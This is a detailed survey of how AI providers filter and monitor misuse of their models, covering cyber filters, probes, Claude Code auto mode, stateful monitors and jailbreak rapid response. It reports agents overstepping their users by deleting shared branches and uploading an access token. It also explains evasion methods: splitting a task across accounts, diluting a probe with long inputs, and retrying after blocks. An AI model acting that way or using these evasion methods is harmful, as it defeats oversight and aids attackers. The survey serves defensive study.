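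Anthropic's automated attacker is a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse. It can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model, undo blocked steps and break the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with that model's ordinary safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. This test is better evidence than the bounty of how well the filters would work against a persistent attacker, but Anthropic had also used automated attacks to train the filters, so the test may resemble the training.

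Several private firms made further attempts, mostly on Opus 4.8 behind similar filters. Trajectory Labs found one approach that got the model to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The firm had developed the approach against an earlier version of the filters and needed five days to adapt it to the final version. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to obtain ransomware and failed. It observed that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together, which is what a filter for long tasks needs to do.

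Anthropic had expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. They roughly did so for complete tasks, but failed in less than a day for single answers. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an updated version of the automated attacker. Trajectory Labs spent a further 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and obtained no complete exploit from that model alone. Its partial successes came from splitting the work into separate, harmless-looking requests and leaving the critical parts to a weaker model.

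### Probes on very long inputs

The growing context is a particular problem for probes. A probe scores each token, and whether it still works on a long input depends on how it combines the scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise cyberattack requests in short inputs, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Each long input contained a short harmful request buried in code from public repositories. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks.

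Averaging token scores dilutes the evidence of harm in a long input. Suppose a request has 200 harmful tokens that score +8 each, and every other token scores −1. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the average is +0.8, which is above a threshold of zero. In an input of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 that a harmless input would get.

An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but the ordinary tokens in a long input can still outweigh them. If each of the 200 harmful tokens has 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they carry 97% of the weight in the short input but only about 3% in the long one. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

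Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution, but false alarms then accumulate, as they do over the steps of a task. The researchers instead compute a weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and take the highest window's score. Averaging dampens isolated spikes, as in Anthropic's probe, and taking the highest window keeps the rest of the input from diluting a harmful passage.

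| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Weighted average over all tokens, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |

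As the last row shows, training on long inputs works too, but their activations don't fit in processor memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The window achieves nearly the same result with short training examples. Among language models used as filters, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41%.

These attacks were long, but the harmful content in each was concentrated in one passage. A ten-token window can find such a passage in a million tokens of code, but it is poorly suited to harm that builds up over many turns. The researchers also tested conversations that begin innocently and gradually become malicious. The windowed probe missed 26.25% of these, even though its training data included similar ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the whole conversation, missed 13.51%. The study covers only what users send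 to the model. An agent's context also includes its own commands and their results, and probes may behave differently on those.

### Judging actions instead of text

Another approach is to ignore most of the text and check what the agent is about to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users approved 93% of the requests, and many stopped reading them. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design.

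Auto mode mainly protects users from their own agent. The cyber filters on Fable 5 treat the user as a possible attacker, whereas auto mode checks whether the agent is going beyond what the user wants. The incidents that prompted it include an agent that deleted shared project branches after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Nobody had malicious intentions in these cases, but the agent, in trying to finish the job, went further than the user would have allowed.

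Actions that can't do much damage, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, run without a check. The classifier checks the rest before they run. It evaluates what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier checks the script's contents. The first stage outputs yes or no in a single token and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons in writing before deciding.

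The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Without the explanations, the agent can't use a plausible justification to sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

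The classifier complements a trace monitor because it never reads the agent's reasoning. It can stop a harmful action even if the model has left its plan out of the trace. A trace monitor may detect a bad plan behind actions that look ordinary.

Anthropic tested the two stages on real tool calls by its employees, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

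| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it inevitably increases misses. Anthropic accepted this to remove about 95% of the false alarms. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

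If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce at least one false alarm in 55% of harmless tasks with 200 checked actions. For this reason, a block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system asks the user how to proceed, or ends the process if no user is present. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a block. Independent errors at 0.4% would produce that share after 26 actions. The team's sessions were probably longer than that in most cases, which would mean that its blocks were concentrated in relatively few of them.

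When a block is correct, letting the agent retry gives it more chances to get past the classifier. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, an agent that makes three attempts at something it shouldn't do has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower because the classifier will tend to classify similar attempts the same way, but if the agent tries a different route each time, the errors are closer to independent.

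Delegation creates another gap, because a subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, and they look like a user's orders to a classifier that watches only the subagent. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. It also checks the subagent's actions when the work comes back, in case something the subagent read has redirected it.

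By August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for most individual customers and small teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual. Still, the gap is large, and it is plausible that attention declines over a long session.

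Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In a separate test with planted instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps.

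### Predicting where an action leads

Auto mode relies on the agent to find a safer alternative after a block. This works for a coding agent, which can pause without making matters worse. But a filter that only refuses doesn't help a car heading for an obstacle, because the car can't safely pause. *From Refusal to Recovery*, a 2026 conference paper by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, proposes a guardrail that predicts whether an action will lead to trouble later and, if so, replaces it with a better one. The idea comes from control engineering, where similar devices override a pilot or a robot just before a mistake becomes irreversible.

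The method requires a number $\ell(s)$ that measures how far a situation $s$ is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is negative once failure has happened. The value of the agent's present position $z$ is then

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is any way of acting from now on, and $s_t$ is the situation at a later time $t$. Each way of acting is scored at the moment it comes closest to failure, and $V$ is the highest of these scores. If $V$ is negative, the agent cannot avoid failure.

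One of the team's tests shows why this differs from checking each step. A shopping agent has a cart worth $469.89 and a budget of $50, and it may remove five of the seven items before checkout. In one run, an unguarded Llama model first removed items for $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have finished at $31.46. Then it removed an item for $14.47. This lowered the total, so a filter that looked only at each removal would have had no grounds to block it. But the best possible final total was now $50.99, so the agent could no longer meet the budget, even with two removals left.

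The guardrail, called ReGuard, is a Llama model with one billion parameters that learns by trial and error in a simulator. It estimates a score $Q$ for each possible action $a$:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big\}$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ describe the situation after the action, $a'$ is the next action, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good outcome can make up for a bad one. The minimum in this formula prevents that, because a safe stretch of road after a collision doesn't undo the collision. In use, the agent's action goes ahead if its score is positive. Otherwise ReGuard substitutes its own choice.

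In a driving simulation where the model received only a written description of the road, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the steering. The rate was 85.2% for a version with direct access to the car's exact position and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training. Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise three other Llama models, and it raised the success rate of each more than the alternatives did.

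One alternative was a monitor, modelled on Llama Guard, trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The team combined it with a recovery driver that succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout. The combination was hardly better than no guardrail, because the monitor flagged the danger only when it was too late to turn. A filter's accuracy on individual steps is of limited use if harm becomes unavoidable several steps before it occurs.

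ReGuard recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail, so it overestimates its ability to recover. In the shopping test, it succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without special training, but eight carts are too few to rank the two.

A larger obstacle is that the method needs a reliable simulator and a fixed rule. A shopping cart meets both conditions. A coding agent could perhaps test a deletion on a copy of the project, but there is no simulator for what a stranger will do with a leaked password or a finished exploit.

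## Detecting harm spread over separate requests

An attacker who expects a filter to stop a long task can divide the task among separate conversations, a technique called decomposition. One conversation might concern a server's configuration, another a crash in an unnamed program, and a third, from a different account, a general programming technique. The attacker then combines the answers on another computer. Each conversation contains only everyday development work, so a filter that judges them one at a time correctly classifies each as harmless. A more accurate filter of the same kind would do the same and still miss the attack.

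### Forbidden results from permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave this argument a general form. Let $P$ be the set of texts that a provider permits and $w$ a text that it forbids. The attacker looks for parts $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ and a structure $S$, meaning a way of putting them together, such that

$$w = S(e_1, \ldots, e_n), \qquad e_i \in P \text{ for every } i$$

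A filter can guarantee that each text it lets through belongs to $P$, but it can't guarantee anything about combinations of those texts, because an attacker can request each part in a fresh context and combine the parts elsewhere using $S$. For example, an attacker could assemble ransomware from functions that can each have legitimate uses. Forbidding the parts as well doesn't solve the problem, because they break down into smaller parts, and eventually into single letters, which any useful model has to be able to write.

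Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the letters example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because someone who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already knows the text. Decomposition helps an attacker only if the parts contain something the attacker lacks and the attacker can work out which parts to request and how to combine them. That would limit it to people with some expertise, but an unguarded model can now do this planning for them.

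Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps. They generated 4,800 candidate questions to find ones that a strong model would refuse and a weak one couldn't answer, and 50 biology questions passed every check. A small open model split each question into innocent-looking ones, put those to the strong model and used the replies to choose an answer. Asking GPT-5 directly got 1.3% of the questions right, because it refused nearly all of them, while decomposition got 50.6%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose from 3.0% to 46.0%. Guessing on these multiple-choice questions would score about 25%, so part of the rise is luck, but the rest is real help that the models had refused to give when asked directly.

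### A campaign against fifty organisations

Attackers already divide their work like this. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly 50 organisations and took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel. Saved notes carried target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions from one session to the next, so no single session had to contain the whole campaign.

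The operators used Claude models less capable than Fable and Mythos, so we can infer little from the case about how the newest cyber filters would have performed. But it does show why a provider needs a way to connect sessions. Anthropic had identified a similar campaign against about thirty organisations in 2025 by piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions.

### What a stateful monitor stores

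A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. Its designer has to decide what to store, which requests belong together, how to add up weak signs of harm, and how much suspicion should trigger closer review by a larger model or a person.

The simplest monitor stores an account's most recent requests and passes them to a classifier together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat this by mixing in harmless questions, which pushed the earlier fragments out of the classifier's limited context. Their monitor instead keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from the account's history, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads this collection and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

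They tested it on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. Judging single requests, Llama Guard 3 ranked a random attack fragment above a random harmless request only 60% of the time (chance would be 50%). Training it on examples of the same attacks raised this to 76%. For whole users, the stored collection raised the corresponding figure from 71% to 86% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, but only from 76% to 79% with the trained Llama Guard. The harmless requests also came from questions about hazardous biology, which made the test harder.

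Dilution still weakens this monitor. If fragments outrank harmless requests 76% of the time, a typical fragment scores below about a quarter of the harmless ones. In a long history, harmless requests can therefore fill most of the 30 places. Collecting more requests would help, but the judge would then have more harmless ones to read.

Giving a monitor more history isn't enough by itself, either. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the side task, and the only one that caught it tracked how suspicion built up.

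### Linking requests from different accounts

A record for each account is no use against someone who opens a new account for every fragment. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, therefore group requests by content, whoever sent them. An ordinary monitor first gives each request, with its context, a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model turns the same text into a list of numbers $e_t$, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system compares it with the average embedding $c_j$ of each existing cluster and picks the closest:

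$$j^* = \arg\max_j \,\langle e_t, c_j\rangle$$

If even the closest cluster is too different, the request starts a new one. Comparing a request with a few cluster averages takes far less time than comparing it with every past conversation, so the check can run before the model replies.

The system keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. When their highest scores add up to more than a set threshold, or when the new request is suspicious enough on its own, a language model reads the new request alongside the related ones and decides whether to refuse it. Suppose the ordinary monitor blocks at 0.8 and five accounts each send a fragment that scores 0.4. The monitor would not block any single fragment, but their scores add up to 2.0, which might be enough to trigger a review. The process is fully automated and adds negligible delay for about 99% of requests.

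To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which a weaker open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, held the plan and gave disguised subtasks to GPT-5.2 agents. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard security exercises by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. The researchers then hid 50 such attacks among records of ordinary coding and web tasks.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
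|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better throughout, and at its best setting it refused roughly half as many harmless conversations. It also flagged attacks up to 31% earlier, although some of that gain comes from counting each missed attack as caught at the end. But a refusal rate of 1.47% is about thirty times the rate Anthropic reports for its production filters. Real traffic also contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

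Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions for two months, with full access to the scores and clusters. They found that changing the vocabulary could spread one attack over neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several related clusters at once. The exercise also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught people developing ordinary jailbreaks, because they try many similar variants, often from several accounts.

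### Accounts that nobody can link

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what any monitor could achieve if attackers use accounts that the provider can't connect. If three new accounts each request one part of a harmful program, they might belong to one attacker or to three strangers with ordinary projects. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so no model, however capable, can tell them apart by analyzing those records.

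The provider can still refuse some of the requests, at a price. Suppose an attack needs four parts, and ten ordinary users make an equivalent request for each. To be sure of stopping the attack, the provider has to refuse one part to everybody, which turns away ten of the 40 ordinary requests. If it may wrongly refuse only $B$ requests on average, the lowest attack success rate it can reach is

$$\text{ASR}^* = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

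Here $D$ is the number of ordinary requests for the least popular part, which is ten in the example. A limit of 1% allows 0.4 wrong refusals out of 40, and the attack still succeeds 96% of the time.

The provider does better if ordinary users return under familiar accounts while attackers always use new ones. In the researchers' data, a rule that treated new accounts more strictly could stop every attack while refusing about 0.8% of the equivalent harmless requests, as long as the attacker tried only once. With two tries, 37% of attacks succeeded, and with sixteen, 92% did.

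The team tested practical monitors on 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. Each monitor was allowed to refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best monitor that stayed within both limits on the main test judged each request together with a summary of earlier ones. It let 97.6% of attacks through. An adaptation of the clustering monitor blocked nothing. Even a monitor given the exact function each request would supply had to refuse 22% of the equivalent harmless requests to stop every attack.

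The two studies used very different harmless traffic, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the gains from clustering. The clustering monitor had to find attack fragments among ordinary coding and web tasks, few of which resembled them. Sun and colleagues matched every fragment with many harmless requests that looked nearly the same. Real traffic probably falls somewhere between the two, and where it falls will depend on the subject, because far more people need help reading a log file than need help with an unusual pathogen.

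The 1% limit is also strict, because it applies only to people whose requests resemble an attack. If those requests make up 1% of all traffic, refusing 22% of them would affect 0.22% of traffic. Some providers might accept that for the worst harms, though it would disproportionately affect security researchers and others who do similar work. Sun and colleagues recommend using evidence from outside the requests, such as verified identities, or making new accounts expensive.

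### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Deployed systems mostly look for patterns after the model has replied. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess each conversation right after it answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The system adds a short hidden instruction to the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether it refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

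Self-assessment takes little computation because the server still holds the model's internal calculations for the conversation (the KV cache). In a conversation with 50 replies where each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, a separate classifier would process 50,000 tokens even if it read each one only once. Self-assessment would process 5,000 if the instruction and assessment total 100 tokens per reply. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation in production at less than 2%.

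Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful exchanges among 10 million a day, these rates would produce about 100,000 false alarms and 78 true ones. No safety team could read them all, which is why the urgency score matters. According to 凤凰网, the system also groups the day's flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several serious flags to the safety team.

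Grouping makes a weak signal much stronger. If false alarms were independent, an organisation with 100 harmless conversations would have less than a one in ten million chance of receiving ten flags, whereas one with 100 harmful conversations would receive about 78. In practice, false alarms cluster, so a security company might receive ten in a morning. The method has still found abuse that other checks missed, including more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Anthropic also uses the results to improve its other classifiers.

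However, grouping can only count existing flags, and Claude has no reason to flag a fragment that looks harmless in its own conversation. Self-assessment is therefore better suited to detecting harm that builds up within a conversation, or repeated misuse by a customer, than to detecting a carefully divided task.

Self-assessment also relies on the model that has just answered. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a small separate classifier is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. If an attacker has convinced Claude that an intrusion is an authorised security test, Claude may repeat that belief in its assessment. The 78% figure doesn't show how often this happens, because it measures agreement with another language model, and a conversation that deceived both would not count as a miss.

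There are still reasons to expect some independence. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered prompts that, when asked directly, they recognised as harmful, so a model that cooperates hasn't necessarily failed to recognise the harm. The assessment also comes after the answer, which may reveal a purpose that the prompt concealed.

In a test reported by 凤凰网, Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, but the attacks' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, partly because attackers could learn from a block which wording to change. Sun and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulation, where an attacker who learned only from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who didn't adapt. Anthropic therefore keeps the assessments hidden so that attackers have nothing to learn from. The test doesn't separate the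 effect of this learning from that of deceiving the model, so a provider would be wise to also run a probe or a separate classifier.

### Logs that customers keep

Nearly all the conversations in a provider's logs belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and banks, hospitals and law firms may have legal duties that limit who can read theirs. Anthropic's compromise with such customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the logs in the customers' own cloud accounts. It opened as a public beta in November 2026.

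The customer also holds the encryption keys. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons. When they find such signs, they create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the case and investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, and nobody may use them to train models or classifiers. If the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the whole system.

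This arrangement is well suited to detecting theft of a customer's access. Several groups in the threat report stole the keys that companies use to connect their software to Claude, and one hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. A provider that groups requests by account would attribute this work to the keys' legitimate owner and might ban the victim, but the owner can easily recognise that none of its employees did the work. The arrangement is also well suited to detecting when a company's own agent breaks into a database it had no permission to enter.

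It works less well if the customer is the attacker, as with the operators who targeted 50 organisations, because the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the service to eligible organisations, but a dishonest employee in the security team could still suppress a case. Also, if each analysis stays within one customer's storage, it would cover only part of a campaign that uses keys stolen from several customers.

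Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends the warning to OpenAI itself, as a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. The data stays with the customer, or with OpenAI under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI can then act against a dishonest customer, but without the conversation its staff may find it hard to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Neither design fully protects privacy, because in both an outside company's software reads every conversation.

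### Delay, rival providers and open models

A nightly search can be too late to prevent harm. In one breach from Anthropic's threat report, the attackers stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, attackers used a single stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The same report describes attackers who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, and a review after the first night could have prevented most of that use. Delayed monitoring mainly limits how long a campaign lasts and how many victims it reaches. When one successful request is enough to cause harm, such as a request for a biological weapon recipe, the provider has to rely on filters that act before the answer arrives.

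An attacker can also space requests far apart. Anthropic keeps its own logs for 30 days, so fragments requested two months apart never appear in the same search. Longer retention would fix this, but it would expose more innocent conversations to theft or misuse.

Keeping logs for longer doesn't help a provider detect requests that went to another company. An attacker can take one part from Claude, another from GPT and a third from an open-weight model. In the attack that Brown and colleagues built, the open-weight model held the plan, so the provider of the stronger model received only the disguised subtasks. Anthropic shares what it learns about attackers with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate, which can connect some cases afterwards. But it can't search a competitor's logs, and a model running on the attacker's own computer may not keep any.

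## Updating filters when new attacks appear

A filter becomes less useful as attackers change their methods, unless its developer updates it. Anthropic planned for this when it first put its classifiers into regular service. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers models that might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company assumes that people will keep finding jailbreaks. Its defence depends partly on learning of each one early and blocking it before many people can use it.

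### From a reported jailbreak to a new filter

The developer first has to find out that a jailbreak exists. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, paying more for one that got the model to answer more questions in more detail. A skilled red-teamer who took 50 hours to find a jailbreak worth the maximum would earn $520 an hour. A criminal buyer might still pay more, so Anthropic also hires threat-intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. If universal jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty, Anthropic takes that as a sign that the bounty is too low.

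Monitoring can reveal jailbreaks that nobody reports. A classifier that reads stored conversations can be larger and slower than a filter, because no user is waiting for it. Anthropic planned to run such classifiers on the bounty traffic too, where it knows people are attacking, to see how many successful attacks the classifiers miss. A careful attacker who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody may still go unnoticed for a long time.

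Grading the report then takes expert time, because a fluent answer about a pathogen may be wrong, and a jailbreak that produces wrong answers is less urgent. In 2025 Anthropic considered how widely people knew the technique, how much of the model's ability it preserved, how many questions it worked on, what a fix would require, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. Underrating a report leaves a serious vulnerability open, and overrating it may cause a lot of disruption for little benefit.

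One reported attack prompt is too little to train a filter on, because the filter might learn only its exact wording. The developer therefore asks a language model to write many variations of the prompt, a technique known as jailbreak proliferation that mostly requires computing time. It can fail if all the variations share a superficial feature, such as an unusual opening phrase, because the filter may learn that feature instead of the attack method.

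Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier on such data. If a filter reads its policy at run time, developers can add a rule by editing the policy text. Probes may take more work, because a developer with several models has to retrain a probe for each one. Anthropic expected a new defence to take weeks or months if an attack exploits a weakness in the system's design.

Testing the new classifier took another one to two hours. The developer has to check that old attacks remain blocked, because training on new examples can make a network worse at what it learned before. Anthropic tested a version it was about to release in 2025 by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and the system blocked 99.7% of the resulting 10,000 test items. Anthropic also replayed attacks from an earlier bounty that had obtained at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The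 new version blocked 98.3% of these attacks, and an older one blocked 93.1%. This comparison probably favors the new version, since people had developed those attacks against an early version of the same system.

Such a collection also has to be large. A filter that misses 1% of attacks still has about a 5% chance of blocking 300 in a row. To be fairly sure that a filter's true miss rate is below 1%, a developer therefore needs to see it block roughly 300 independent attacks without a miss, and variations on one reported prompt aren't independent.

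An updated filter also needs testing on harmless requests, because training on new attacks can make it flag more of them. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of reported attacks, the share it wrongly flagged in a set of doctoral-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data could probably reverse this, but writing and checking that data also takes time.

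The developer can then run the new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did for a month with the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This measures the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, a filter with a flag rate of 0.05% would flag about 208 exchanges in an hour, give or take 28. A rise of one fifth, to 250, would usually be visible within that hour, although a longer trial would cover more kinds of customers. But if one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the hour would contain only about four, too few to measure how much harm the filter catches.

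Releasing an updated filter can take longer than training and testing it combined. Anthropic reported that new classifiers sometimes took days to reach production. The software around the filter can also fail. If the output classifiers stopped working and the model kept answering harmful questions, Anthropic would consider that worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available.

### Learning from a single example

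The experiment behind this approach is *Rapid Response* (2024), in which Peng and colleagues measured how quickly a defence could recover after a jailbreak had beaten it. Researchers had been trying without success to find a defence that no jailbreak could beat.

One study compared five defences, each of which received a few examples of known kinds of jailbreak and used a language model to generate more. The most effective was an input classifier fine-tuned on the generated examples. After one example of each kind, it reduced the success rate of further attacks of those kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15. The quality of the model that generated the examples and the number it generated both made a large difference.

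The difference between a 240-fold and a 15-fold reduction matters a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying. If attacks succeeded 24% of the time before the update, the first reduction would leave a success rate of 0.1% and the second 1.6%. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and about an 80% chance at the higher one. An attacker whose technique has just stopped working has good reason to look for an unfamiliar variant.

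Anthropic later tested the idea on attacks by real people. It split about 16,000 prompts from the red-teamers who had attacked its first prototype into an earlier and a later half. Training on variations of the earlier half reduced the success rate on the later half from 11% (about 880 prompts) to 0.53% (about 42). Splitting by date is sensible because developers also have to use past attacks to stop new ones. However, the people who wrote the later prompts had never tried to get past the updated classifier. Many were probably still refining ideas from the earlier half, which would make the later attacks easier to recognise.

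By 2026, developers routinely retrained filters after reports of new attacks. OpenAI patched the GPT-5.6 filters after its own automated search found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic retrained a cyber filter in response to a single outside report about Fable 5.

### How long a jailbreak remains usable

The time an update takes determines how often attackers have something that works. If new public jailbreaks appear at random, once every $T$ days on average, and each works for $R$ days before the developer blocks it, the chance that at least one works on a given day is about

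$$1 - e^{-R/T}$$

| Days each jailbreak works | One new jailbreak every 30 days | One new jailbreak every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 28.3% | 10.5% |

Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. It also expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. If each fix took ten days and new jailbreaks appeared at random times, meeting that target would require them to appear no more than about once every 45 to 95 days on average. A jailbreak is available from the day it becomes public, so any delay before Anthropic notices it makes the target harder to meet.

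Anthropic argues that being exposed one day in ten is tolerable for biological and chemical weapons. It expects a person without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because new problems come up as the work proceeds. A jailbreak that stops working after a few days would leave that person stuck. However, someone could collect questions in advance and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak works. Anthropic concedes that a short period of access might be enough to draw up a plan that the attacker could then carry out alone, though it considers this less likely.

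The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, because some breaches take only a few hours. A fix that arrives in three days would protect later victims but not the first.

### Testing with attackers who adapt

Fixed test sets overstate how robust a filter is, because real attackers adapt to the defence, and reasoning models can now automate the search for attacks that work. A more realistic test lets red-teamers see what the filter blocks and keep changing their approach. They need much more than access to the finished product to do this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

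Testers received prototypes of the filters before release, when a redesign was still practical. They also received several versions of the model, with protection ranging from none to full, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to each layer of defence in turn. A helpful-only version let them measure how much detail an answer lost in getting past the filter. Anthropic also shared its designs, a list of known weaknesses and detailed rules on what the filters should block.

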